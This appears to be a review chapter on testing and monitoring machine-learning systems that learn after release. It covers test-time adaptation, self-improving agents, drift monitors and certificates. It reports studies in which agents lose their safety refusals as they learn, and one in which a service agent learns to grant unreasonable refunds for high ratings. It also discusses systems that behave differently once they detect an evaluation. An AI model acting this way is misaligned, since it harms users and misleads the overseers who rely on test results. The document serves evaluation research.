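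Later work confirms that the order of the test data can change which method looks best. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that a rival method, BATCLIP, was slightly ahead on shuffled batches, while the paper's own method was far ahead when the classes arrived one after another. A model without adaptation got the same accuracy in every order. In *ADVMEM* (2025), even a method designed for correlated data lost 28% of its performance when kinds of object appeared in bursts.

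Errors can also build up over a long stream. Many of these methods train the model on its own guesses, so a wrong guess makes similar wrong guesses more likely. Eventually the model may give the same few answers whatever the input, which researchers call model collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested this on long streams of images in which one kind of distortion gradually gives way to another.

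| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| REM | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| CMF | 61.5% | 51.5% | 1.8% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| ROID with resets at fixed intervals | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ROID with resets when answers become too alike | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

REM gains 11 points on the easy stream but falls below the unadapted model on the hard one. An operator who tested only under mild conditions would choose REM.

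The last row is the method that Lim and colleagues propose, which doesn't need labels. It averages the model's raw scores over a batch, turns them into a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$, and computes the concentration $\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. With 1,000 classes, this is about −6.9 if the answers are evenly spread and 0 if they are all the same class. When the concentration rises above its own recent average, the method restores the original weights, starting with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin.

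*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), however, found no collapse when it ran three methods through a stream of six distortions without resetting them. When a distortion returned after 160 batches of other kinds, accuracy was the same as before or slightly better. But this stream had only 256 batches, while Lim's group followed accuracy for up to 110,000. EATA, one of the three methods, did collapse on Lim's hard stream. Reports that a method is stable should therefore include the length of the stream and the kind of distortion.

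### Agents that learn unsafe habits

Language-model agents can improve by learning from their own work. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), an agent operating web applications kept a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts, and its success rate on chains of three tasks rose from 32% to 47%. Such gains give operators a good reason to let agents learn, and testers need to find out what else changes as agents learn.

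Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after several kinds of self-improvement. In two of the experiments, agents improved at ordinary coding, and the researchers then asked them to write harmful code. The rows cover different models, so only the before-and-after comparisons are meaningful.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful code produced before | Harmful code produced after |
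|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: lessons from three rounds of coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of reorganising the steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

These agents became less careful although nobody trained them to. The improved workflow wrote three drafts and picked one, which is sensible for code, but it could favour the most detailed draft, and for a harmful request that may also be the most harmful. Telling the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

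The timing of the decline depended on what was changing. Shao's group had two models train themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had set, and measured safety every ten steps. It fell gradually, so an early trend was a useful warning. The group also ran a customer service agent with a memory through 100 simulated interactions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, some time after round 50 the agent had refunded a customer with an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and learned that refunds bring high ratings. Extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have given no warning. Each measurement used only ten test queries, so this run is better evidence that a sudden change can happen than of how often it does.

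In another of the group's experiments, leading models with a memory took actions, in more than 60% of cases, that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without a memory. The researchers had written the memories by hand, so the experiment shows how agents act on a misleading memory but not how often ordinary use produces one.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABench* that comparing averages before and after learning doesn't establish that learning caused a particular failure. Their benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each sequence starts with five tasks from which the agent can learn and ends with five safety tests. A second agent, identical except that it can't learn, takes the same tests. If only the learning agent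 fails, a language model checks whether the failure is linked to something the agent wrote down earlier. In one example, feedback on an early task led an agent to adopt a rule that helped with that task but later made it disclose access details that the recipient didn't need.

The learning agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but every comparison also found safety failures that the judge traced to learning. The non-learning agents stayed safe, partly because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept only tests that the non-learning agent passed at first, then reworded them to find cases where only the learning agent failed. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but it produces much higher failure rates than a user should expect from ordinary requests.

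Whether a failure involves an attacker can also be a matter of degree. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) first gives an agent a task in which a harmless label such as "monitoring" covers an unsafe procedure, then gives it a genuine monitoring task. It tests whether the agent has stored the unsafe procedure under that label and uses it again. Only the first task contains anything malicious. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several more 2026 benchmarks on memories and skills that go wrong, including one on persistent flattery.

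### Fine-tuning and learning in use

Training can have unexpectedly broad effects. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) deliberately fine-tuned language models on insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in areas unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention another case, in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more likely to bring up goblins.

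Shao and colleagues stress that Betley's group selected the insecure examples, whereas their own agents began to behave badly without anyone choosing unsafe data. This difference matters for testing because someone who fine-tunes a model chooses the data, decides when to stop, and can test the result before anyone uses it. A system that learns in use gets its data from whatever its users do, and people are already using it when it changes.

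Fine-tuning results show that a narrow change to a model's weights can have wide effects, so when a system learns in use, testing only the skill it has been practising isn't enough. However, these results don't establish whether ordinary use would cause a change like the one caused by training on insecure code. They are also less relevant to an agent whose weights stay fixed and whose notes change, since an operator can read the notes.

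### Simulated histories

Tests before and after learning cover one history, but a deployed system may have thousands of copies, each with different users. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying many histories before release by running many copies in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can do no harm, and giving each a long series of interactions. The tester can script the inputs, have simulated users react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the tester pauses learning and tests what the system can do and what it tends to do.

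*SEABench* appeared a few months after the proposal and follows this design on a small scale, with one short learning phase in each history. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) independently argues for judging long-running agents by how they develop.

The second half of the proposal is a monitor that forecasts behaviour. Each training example consists of the system's state at one pause, its next interactions and its results at a later pause. A tester who runs 200 copies through 100 sessions each, testing them at the start and after every tenth session, gets 2,000 examples of what happens over the next ten sessions. Once the system is in use, the monitor could warn, while there is still time to step in, that a copy is likely to become unsafe. The monitor's probabilities also need to be calibrated.

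Shuffling the data causes the same problem here. If the tester splits the 2,000 examples at random, nearly every test case will resemble examples the monitor trained on, because examples from the same copy are alike. A fair test keeps whole histories out of the training data, and a harder test keeps out whole types of user.

This kind of forecasting is at an early stage. Pacchiardi's group cites one example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence accumulates within one conversation. Forecasting over months is harder because the system's actions influence what its users do next.

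### Small differences and several end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles, both familiar from the study of physical systems. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting states grows exponentially. If the states begin a distance $\delta_0$ apart, then after $t$ sessions the distance is roughly

$$\delta_t = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 per session, that the tester knows the state to within 0.001, and that forecasts become useless once the error reaches 0.1. They then last $\ln(100)/0.1$, or about 46 sessions. Measuring the state ten times more precisely adds only 23 more. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, even though they know the equations well. Random variation in the system's outputs doesn't remove the problem, since random systems can also amplify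 small differences.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Suppose a customer service agent looks up its last five highly rated cases and offers a refund if at least three of them involved one, and every customer gives a high rating. If the agent starts with no refunds in its memory, it will never offer one on its own. But if a manager orders refunds for three customers in a row because of a faulty product, the agent will offer refunds to everyone from then on. A sandbox whose simulated products never break would reveal only the first end state. Something similar may have happened to Shao's agent around round 60.

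It is unclear how common either obstacle is in current AI systems. Pacchiardi's group considers both plausible and calls for experiments. Either can occur without the other, so a tester who finds no chaos still has to look for other end states.

For both obstacles, finding a problem is much easier than ruling one out. A tester can demonstrate sensitivity with two nearly identical copies that drift far apart, and a bad end state with one history that leads to it. To show that neither problem exists, the tester would need to know about every state the system could reach.

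Sampling allows a weaker claim. If a share $p$ of histories end badly, the chance that $N$ independent simulated histories all end well is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/N$. If 300 simulated histories all end well, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of histories end badly. If 100,000 customers each have their own copy, about 1,000 copies could still end badly. The claim holds only if the simulated histories are a fair sample of real ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who will choose an atypical history.

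### Making a system easier to predict

Instead of accepting these obstacles, developers could design systems that avoid them. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four approaches.

**Contractive updates** bring two copies of a system closer together when both have the same experience. Suppose each update multiplies the distance between the copies by $c$, which is less than 1, and differences in their experience add at most $\varepsilon$ at each update. Two copies that start out identical then stay within $\varepsilon/(1-c)$ of each other, however long they run. With $c = 0.9$, that limit is $10\varepsilon$. The fixed-memory anomaly detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed behaves this way as long as its copies accept the same points, because each new point reduces the weight of everything older. The drawback is that the system gradually forgets what it learned long ago, including things its users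 still need.

Giving a system the goal of seeking novelty makes it harder to predict, but it then visits states that a tester would otherwise miss. The system is steadier if its goal is to avoid surprises, but it may get stuck in a bad state.

**Gated adaptation** stops a system from accumulating more experience than the forecasts cover. If the forecasts are reliable for 46 sessions, the operator could halt learning after 40 and test again.

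**Circuit breakers** pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that a copy has become unpredictable. They depend on timely detection, which is hardest when the change is sudden.

One objection to the whole programme is that a general-purpose learning system may be unable to avoid either obstacle. Pacchiardi's group replies that only experiments can settle this, which is fair but leaves open what to do if the objection is right. Sandboxes would still help find bad histories, but operators couldn't rely on the forecasts.

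The group disagrees with others who think existing tools are enough. Output filters can stop some harmful content, but the group argues that a system may develop abilities or tendencies that the filters detect too late or not at all. Developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see how they might behave. The group agrees that the aim is similar but points out that these tests don't use information about what a particular copy has encountered since release.

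A simpler alternative is to test the system after every update, as researchers do in traditional online learning. Pacchiardi's group considers this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user, but it is practical for the card issuer, which has one classifier, one task and one update a week. The issuer can test each new classifier against the current one and keep whichever does better.

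### How testing changes the tested system

Any system that learns from its inputs may also learn from ordinary test cases, just as a fraud detector can learn from test attacks that its owner replays every quarter. Shao's simulation of the service agent used ten test queries every ten rounds, for a total of 100, the same as the number of customer interactions. If the agent had also stored the test queries, they would have made up half its memory, and it would no longer have been the agent whose development the tester set out to follow.

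The simplest precaution is to switch learning off during the test, as Das and colleagues did. They also told the agents whether they had completed a task but never showed them their safety scores, which might have changed how the agents behaved. Switching learning off doesn't work for test-time adaptation, because a model that adapts to each batch before answering is a different model without the adaptation. The tester can instead copy the whole system, let the copy learn during the test and then delete it. The copy needs its own version of every memory store, or its notes will end up in the original.

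Test results can shape a system even if it is never trained on a test case. Suppose the card issuer tries 20 candidate updates that are all equally good, tests each on a separate sample of 100 frauds, and keeps the one with the best score. If the true detection rate is 60%, each measured score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will be about 9 points too high on average. If the issuer reports that score, it will mistake luck for an improvement in the detector. A second set of cases that isn't used to choose updates gives an unbiased estimate.

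A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise the concern that systems that choose their own tasks might explore differently once they detect an evaluation. A system with memory has more opportunities to learn the signs of a test. If a tester's fictional customers always use the same ten names and never return goods, an agent could learn to associate those names with strict marking and take more care with them than with real customers.

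A tester can check for this with pairs of requests that are identical in substance, where one carries the usual signs of a test and the other imitates real traffic as closely as possible. If the agent is more careful with the first, the scores from ordinary tests are too favourable. If it treats both alike, it may have ignored the signs, or it may have recognised both as tests from a detail the tester forgot to disguise.

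## How can monitoring show that a deployed system no longer matches its test results?

The card issuer can test each new classifier before switching it on, but customers and fraudsters keep changing their behavior afterwards. Monitoring means measuring a system in use, partly to find out whether the release test results still hold. If the detector found 40 frauds among the 100 cards it ranked most suspicious in the test, the issuer wants to know soon after that rate changes.

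*On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning* (Cody, Li and Beling, 2024) says that a drift test's description must state how to compare current data with reference data, how large a difference counts as drift, and what alert should follow. The difficult choices are what to compare and where to set the threshold.

### What an operator can watch

| What the operator watches | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Usual delay |
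|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A broken data feed or a new group of customers | New frauds that look like ordinary purchases | Minutes to days |
| Outputs | A jump in alerts, or a model that gives every case the same answer | Errors that leave the mix of answers unchanged | Minutes to days |
| Confidence | Cases that are hard for the model | Confident mistakes | Minutes to days |
| Internal activity | Unfamiliar inputs that simple statistics overlook | A change in the correct answers | Minutes to days |
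| Labelled errors | A fall in accuracy on the cases that get labels | Errors on cases that nobody checks | Days to months |
| Downstream outcomes, such as money lost to fraud | Harm, including harm from the way people use the system | The cause of the harm | Weeks to years |

The first four need no labels, so they are fast and take little work. Medical imaging monitors often depend on them, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes. CheXstray, one such monitor, compares recent scans with a reference set. It calculates a single drift score from the data stored with each scan, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed description of the image from a separate neural network. Other monitors use CUSUM charts, which keep a running total of departures from the expected value, so many small departures in the same direction eventually trigger an alarm.

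None of these four signals measures whether the answers are right. For example, monitoring outputs and confidence would not have exposed Nguyen and Nguyen's targeted attack on test-time adaptation.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from age alone. If the hospital starts to treat more young adults, the inputs change, but the predictions may get better, because the training data included plenty of young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If it instead starts to treat patients much older than any in the training data, the predictions may be badly wrong.

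In a third case, a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children. The model underestimates the risk for every infected child, but the patients' ages are the same as before, so a monitor that tracks inputs detects no change. This is concept drift, and the hospital can detect it only by finding out which patients became ill.

An input alarm is a reason to investigate, and the absence of one is weak evidence that the model still works. An operator who retrains after every input alarm will waste money and may replace a good model with a worse one.

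### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

Suppose that the issuer compares the detector with its release figure every week, using a statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the weekly tests are independent and the detector never gets worse, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

Staff who have investigated several false alarms may then ignore a real one.

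Repeatedly checking a deployed system can raise too many false alarms, even when each check uses all the data since release. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated sequences of yes-or-no results with a known average and computed a textbook lower bound on that average, which should be wrong 10% of the time. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, it kept to that rate. When they recomputed it as the data came in, the share of sequences with at least one false alarm soon rose well above 10%.

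The usual correction is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the tests. With 52 weekly tests, each gets about 0.1% instead of 5%. This keeps the yearly total below 5%, but it makes real declines harder to detect, and the issuer has to decide the number of tests in advance. If there is no end date, the shares have to keep shrinking. Under one common scheme, the test in week 52 gets about 0.001%.

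### A score that is valid at every look

A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score whose expected value never exceeds 1 while the system is sound. Suppose that at least 40% of the cards the investigators check should be fraudulent, and the issuer fears a fall to 30%. The score starts at 1. For each fraudulent card, the issuer multiplies it by $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$, and for each genuine one by $0.70/0.60 \approx 1.17$. If the true rate is 40%, the expected multiplier is

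$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{6} = 1$$

If the true rate is higher than 40%, the expected multiplier is below 1. Let $S_n$ be the score after $n$ cards. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm:

$$P(S_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$, the issuer raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who brings €1 to a fair game. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching €20, she could stop there and leave with more than €1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The issuer can therefore check the score after every card, for years, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

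| Frauds among the day's 100 cards | Multiplier for the day |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 |
| 35 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 79 |

If the catch drops to 30 on the first day, the score is 8.7 that evening and 75 the next evening, so the alarm goes off on the second day.

Smaller declines take longer to detect. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) approximates the number of observations needed as $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average growth of the score's logarithm per observation. If the rate falls from 40% to 30%, the logarithm of a score designed for that decline grows by about 0.0216 per card, so detection takes about 139 cards. If the rate falls only to 38%, the logarithm of a score designed for that smaller decline grows by 0.00084 per card, and detection takes about 3,600 cards, or five weeks of checks. The score designed for 30% would usually shrink in this case and might never raise an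 alarm. The issuer can guard against missing a small decline by averaging several scores, each designed for a different decline, because the average of valid scores is also valid.

Good performance can also delay detection of a later drop. After ten normal days, the score in the example is below one billionth. If the catch then drops to 30, the score takes 12 days to reach 20. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Prinster and colleagues also use, starts a new score every day and adds the scores together. With an alarm at 1,000, it would detect the same drop on the fourth day. Its guarantee is weaker, since a false alarm will come eventually, but the average wait for one is at least 1,000 days.

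An overall score can miss a decline in a small group of customers, so the issuer can keep a separate score for each of five customer types. If it sets each alarm at 100 instead of 20, each score has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm across the five is at most 5%.

An alarm from any of these scores shows that fewer of the checked cards are fraudulent, but it does not identify the cause, which could be a drop in overall fraud.

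### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test that ignores harmless shifts by definition. The operator chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in error that doesn't matter. The test computes an upper bound $U$ on the error rate at release and a lower bound $L_t$ on the error rate in use, which is valid at every look. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

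If the upper bound on the error rate at release is 9% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the test raises an alarm when the data show that the error rate in use exceeds 14%. The test makes no assumption about how the data shift, but it needs a loss with a fixed maximum, independent cases, and correct labels for at least some of those cases.

In one experiment, a neural network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50. The tolerance was set at 10 points, and the procedure was repeated 50 times for each distortion. Some distortions did not harm the network. Only moving the digit within the image consistently caused alarms, although this is arguably the distortion that disturbs a human reader least. In another experiment, fog over photographs consistently did harm only at the strongest of three levels. An operator who judged the distortions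 by eye would have overestimated the danger of some and underestimated the danger of others.

### Telling which shifts the system can adapt to

An error tracker can show that a model has got worse, but not whether the inputs or the correct answers have changed. *WATCH* is a method for telling these apart. It works with models that predict a range for a value, such as a patient's medical costs for the year, where the range should contain the true value 90% of the time.

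When the true figure arrives, the method calculates the share of reference cases with a larger error than the new one. While nothing changes, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors grow, small shares become more common. The method tracks this with a running score. A simple version multiplies the score by 1.4 when the share is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9, and the multiplier averages 1 if the shares are evenly spread.

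A second score watches only the inputs. When it passes a threshold, the method starts to reweight the reference cases so that they resemble the new ones. If young adults have become twice as common, for example, each young adult among the reference cases counts about double. If the reweighting works, the shares are evenly spread again and the main score stays low. The two scores together suggest a diagnosis:

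| Input score | Main score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | An input shift that the reweighting has dealt with |
| High | High | An input shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

The diagnosis can be wrong if two things change at once. If a new microbe arrives just as the hospital starts seeing more older patients, both scores would rise, and the hospital might blame the patients' age.

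Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a survey of medical expenses, with a harmless input shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The version without reweighting raised unnecessary alarms, even though its ranges contained the true figure more often after the shift than before. The reweighted version raised none and narrowed its ranges. On photographs with altered brightness, the reweighted version raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did for the strongest, when 70% of the images had been brightened.

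They then changed the relation between inputs and answers and counted how many cases passed between the change and the alarm. The table compares *WATCH* with the error tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas. In the first pair of columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the second pair, which uses restarts, the limit is an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases.

| Data | *WATCH*, no restarts | Error tracking, no restarts | *WATCH*, restarts | Error tracking, restarts |
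|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

*WATCH* was at least three times as fast at detection as the error tracker without restarts. Restarting the error tracker removed most of that advantage, but takes far more computing time on long streams. Reweighting helps avoid unnecessary alarms, but it did not speed up detection, since the unweighted version was about as fast.

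The monitored models in these experiments stayed fixed, and each true answer arrived right after the prediction. The general theory behind *WATCH* also assumes that new cases can depend on which cases came before, but not on the order in which they came. Earlier versions of the paper did not include this condition. Fraudsters who respond to last week's blocked payments could easily violate it.

### Monitoring with few labels

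Labels are often scarce because people have to produce them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from another model. Suppose an automated judge finds errors in 8% of a chatbot's answers. On a small sample that people have also checked, the judge finds errors in 9% and the people in 12%. The judge's error rate is 3 points too low on the sample, so the estimated error rate for all answers is 8% + 3% = 11%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a better judge makes it more precise.

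In the tests, each step supplied one case with a true label and 15 without. On images with increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A third method, which used no true labels, never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only method at about step 530. The choice of judge made a larger difference, with the average alarm coming at step 509 for the weakest judge and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1.

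The extra labels thus removed only part of the delay. Some of the rest arises because these methods track the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a chatbot's error rate is 5% for 100 weeks, then jumps to 15%. The average takes another 100 weeks to reach the limit. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a separate test at every step, which is similar to the daily restarts above.

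*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that applies the same idea to batches such as a week of live traffic. GLIDE's false-alarm guarantee is only approximate and requires a reasonable number of human labels in every batch.

### Declines measured over years

Gradual declines are common in tests on historical data. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who examined 128 combinations of models and data sets from several fields and found that performance declined over time in 91% of them. According to the article, this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will decline. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* lists some ordinary causes of decline in medicine, including new treatment guidelines, changes in how common a disease is, and new laboratory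 hardware.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) replayed more than 20 years of US mortgage data through models that predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model can badly underestimate the number of early repayments while still correctly identifying which loans are most likely to be repaid early. An error in the number needs only an adjustment to the overall level of the predictions, but the model needs a review if it no longer identifies the right loans.

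Xu separates them by taking the month's number of repayments as given and asking which loans they were. Suppose that exactly one of two loans is repaid early, and that the model gives loan A three times the odds of loan B. The probability that it was A is

$$\frac{3^{\beta}}{3^{\beta}+1}$$

where the slope $\beta$ measures how well the model's distinctions hold up. At $\beta = 1$ the probability is 75%, as the model predicts. At $\beta = 0.7$ it is 68%, and at $\beta = 0$ the model's scores are useless. The overall level of repayments cancels out of the formula, so a refinancing wave doesn't affect it.

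For this type of model, the slope was 0.759 in 2001–2003. Over the next 12 years, it was 0.710 for a model that Xu froze in 2003 and 0.875 for one that he retrained every January. The frozen model's decline was statistically clear but stayed within the 0.10 tolerance he had set in advance. The overall level, however, went outside its tolerance for every model he tested. A bank using these models would have needed to correct the level repeatedly but would have had no urgent reason to replace the frozen model.

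Xu also examined AUC, a popular measure of how well a model ranks cases. Here, it is the chance that a loan repaid early has a higher score than one that was not. He simulated repayments with a constant slope, using the real loans and monthly totals. For the retrained model, the simulation reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in AUC in 2004–2015 and 70% in the following decade. The uncertainty is wide (57% to 100% for the first figure), but much of the monthly variation in AUC is probably unrelated to the model getting better or worse.

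### When the monitored system adapts

An update can set off an alarm by improving the system. One of Xu's monitors raises an alarm when no constant slope fits the data. It raised one for the retrained model in January 2005, the month of the model's first retraining after monitoring began, and the slope had gone up. In simulations with a constant slope, the monitor raised an alarm at any point in those 12 years in only about 6% of runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An operator needs to know the direction of a change and the dates of all updates before deciding what an alarm means.

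**Out-of-date calibration.** An update can also disable a monitor without triggering an alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for models that adapt to unlabelled inputs. It uses the model's own uncertainty to estimate its errors. Suppose the model is uncertain about 30% of current cases, and at release it was uncertain but correct on 6%. The monitor subtracts the 6% from the 30% to estimate that at least 24% of current answers are wrong. This estimate holds as long as the share of uncertain but correct answers has not risen since release by more than the current share of confident mistakes.

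The monitor needs a threshold for "uncertain", and one chosen at release soon stops working. Tent, the simple method from the poisoning experiments, makes a model more confident with every update, so with a fixed threshold fewer and fewer cases would count as uncertain, whether or not the answers were right. Schirmer's group therefore runs each adapted model on the same 1,000 labelled cases from before release and chooses the new threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

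With this recalibration, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on heavily distorted photographs, whichever adaptation method the model used. It raised no alarm on undistorted photographs or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a collapse in which the model gave every image the same label, which the group had caused by setting Tent's learning rate too high.

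The original monitor failed with methods that adapt only a network's last layer, because these made the model about equally uncertain about everything. Measuring how far each image lay from the typical member of its nearest class fixed this. But the failure was detectable only because the correct labels were available. An operator without labels would have seen no alarm and assumed that the system was working, so even a monitor designed to work without labels needs an occasional check against some.

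**A moving baseline.** Many monitors compare current data with recent data so that seasonal changes don't cause constant alarms, but this can hide a slow decline. Suppose the issuer compares each week's average daily catch with the average of the previous four weeks, and the catch falls by half a card every week. Each week's average is then only 1.25 cards below the baseline, while chance alone moves a weekly average by about 2. After 40 weeks, the catch has fallen from 40 to 20, and no single comparison has looked alarming. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a related weakness in scores that test for any change in the data, including *WATCH*. Such a score can start to fall again once the shifted data become the "new normal". The issuer should therefore keep the release figure as a second, fixed baseline.

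**Late labels.** If the issuer waits a month before counting undisputed purchases as genuine, its complete error figures are for a classifier it has since replaced about four times. Any fault they show may have disappeared, or every later classifier may have inherited it. To find out, the issuer can run the current classifier on the month-old transactions, if it did not train that classifier on them. The issuer also has to record which version scored each transaction so that it can assign the errors to the right classifier.

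A model can appear less accurate when people act on its predictions. Suppose that a hospital's model raises 100 sepsis alerts, and 60 of these patients would have developed sepsis without treatment. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent 40 of the cases. The records now show 20 patients with sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, so only 20% of the alerts appear correct instead of 60%. Preventing more cases would lower the model's apparent accuracy further. If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model will learn that the 40 patients who avoided sepsis because of treatment were not at risk.

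A hospital can't ethically withhold alerts from a random group of patients just to measure the model, so it has to take treatment into account when it scores the alerts. The card issuer has an easier task because its investigators can phone a cardholder and ask about a purchase even if the issuer has blocked it.

### What practitioners say they lack

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with specialists from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 people from universities and companies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the participants' comments and material from 87 papers. It records what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common each difficulty is.

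Many of the complaints concern inputs that the statistical methods assume are available. A sequential test needs a baseline and a tolerance, but participants asked how to set baselines and what size of deviation should trigger a review. It also needs correct labels, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. Asking users for feedback is a poor substitute, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. An error rate based on their answers would be too high and would change whenever the mix of respondents changed.

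Other obstacles are organisational. A company that uses another firm's model may have no access to the data needed to monitor it. Logs can contain personal information that the company may not be allowed to share. Monitoring also costs money and needs trained staff, and customers may not want to pay for it.

One participant asked how a "tighter loop between monitoring and interventions" affects the monitoring of drift. The question applies to every adaptive system that retrains in response to alarms. If the issuer retrains whenever the catch falls below 35, its records will show short dips and recoveries, and a slow decline in how well retraining works will be hard to see. The issuer can reveal that decline by also recording how often it retrains and how high the catch climbs each time.

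Participants also said it was unclear what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospital departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance. A warning leads to an investigation, and the department suspends the tool if patients are at risk. Staff retrain the model only after they have found the cause, because retraining does not fix a problem such as a faulty scanner.

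## Can a mathematical guarantee survive an update?

Monitoring detects a decline only after it has begun. A certificate is meant to rule out certain failures in advance, but it applies to one system, usually a network with fixed weights.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the usual form of such a claim:

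$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \ \psi(f(x))$$

A mathematical guarantee is a proof that the output of a network $f$ satisfies a condition $\psi$ for every input in a set $\mathcal{X}$, whereas a test tries only some of those inputs. An update replaces $f$, so the guarantee needs a new proof unless the old one relied only on things the update didn't change.

### Certifying a classifier with noise

Randomised smoothing works on large networks because it assumes nothing about their structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy and take the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of the copies, more than half, get the winning answer. Then no change to the image smaller than

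$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

In the proof, an attacker shifts the image by a distance $d$, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies equally. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the classifier's answers can differ between them. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and the winning share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. This stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$.

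With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. If an update lowers $p$ to 0.80, the radius shrinks to 0.42, and the old certificate no longer holds. The new classifier may still withstand changes between 0.42 and 1.16, but there is no proof that it does. Cohen and colleagues showed that the formula is tight: for any change larger than $R$, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect the loss, because the classifier still gives this image the same label.

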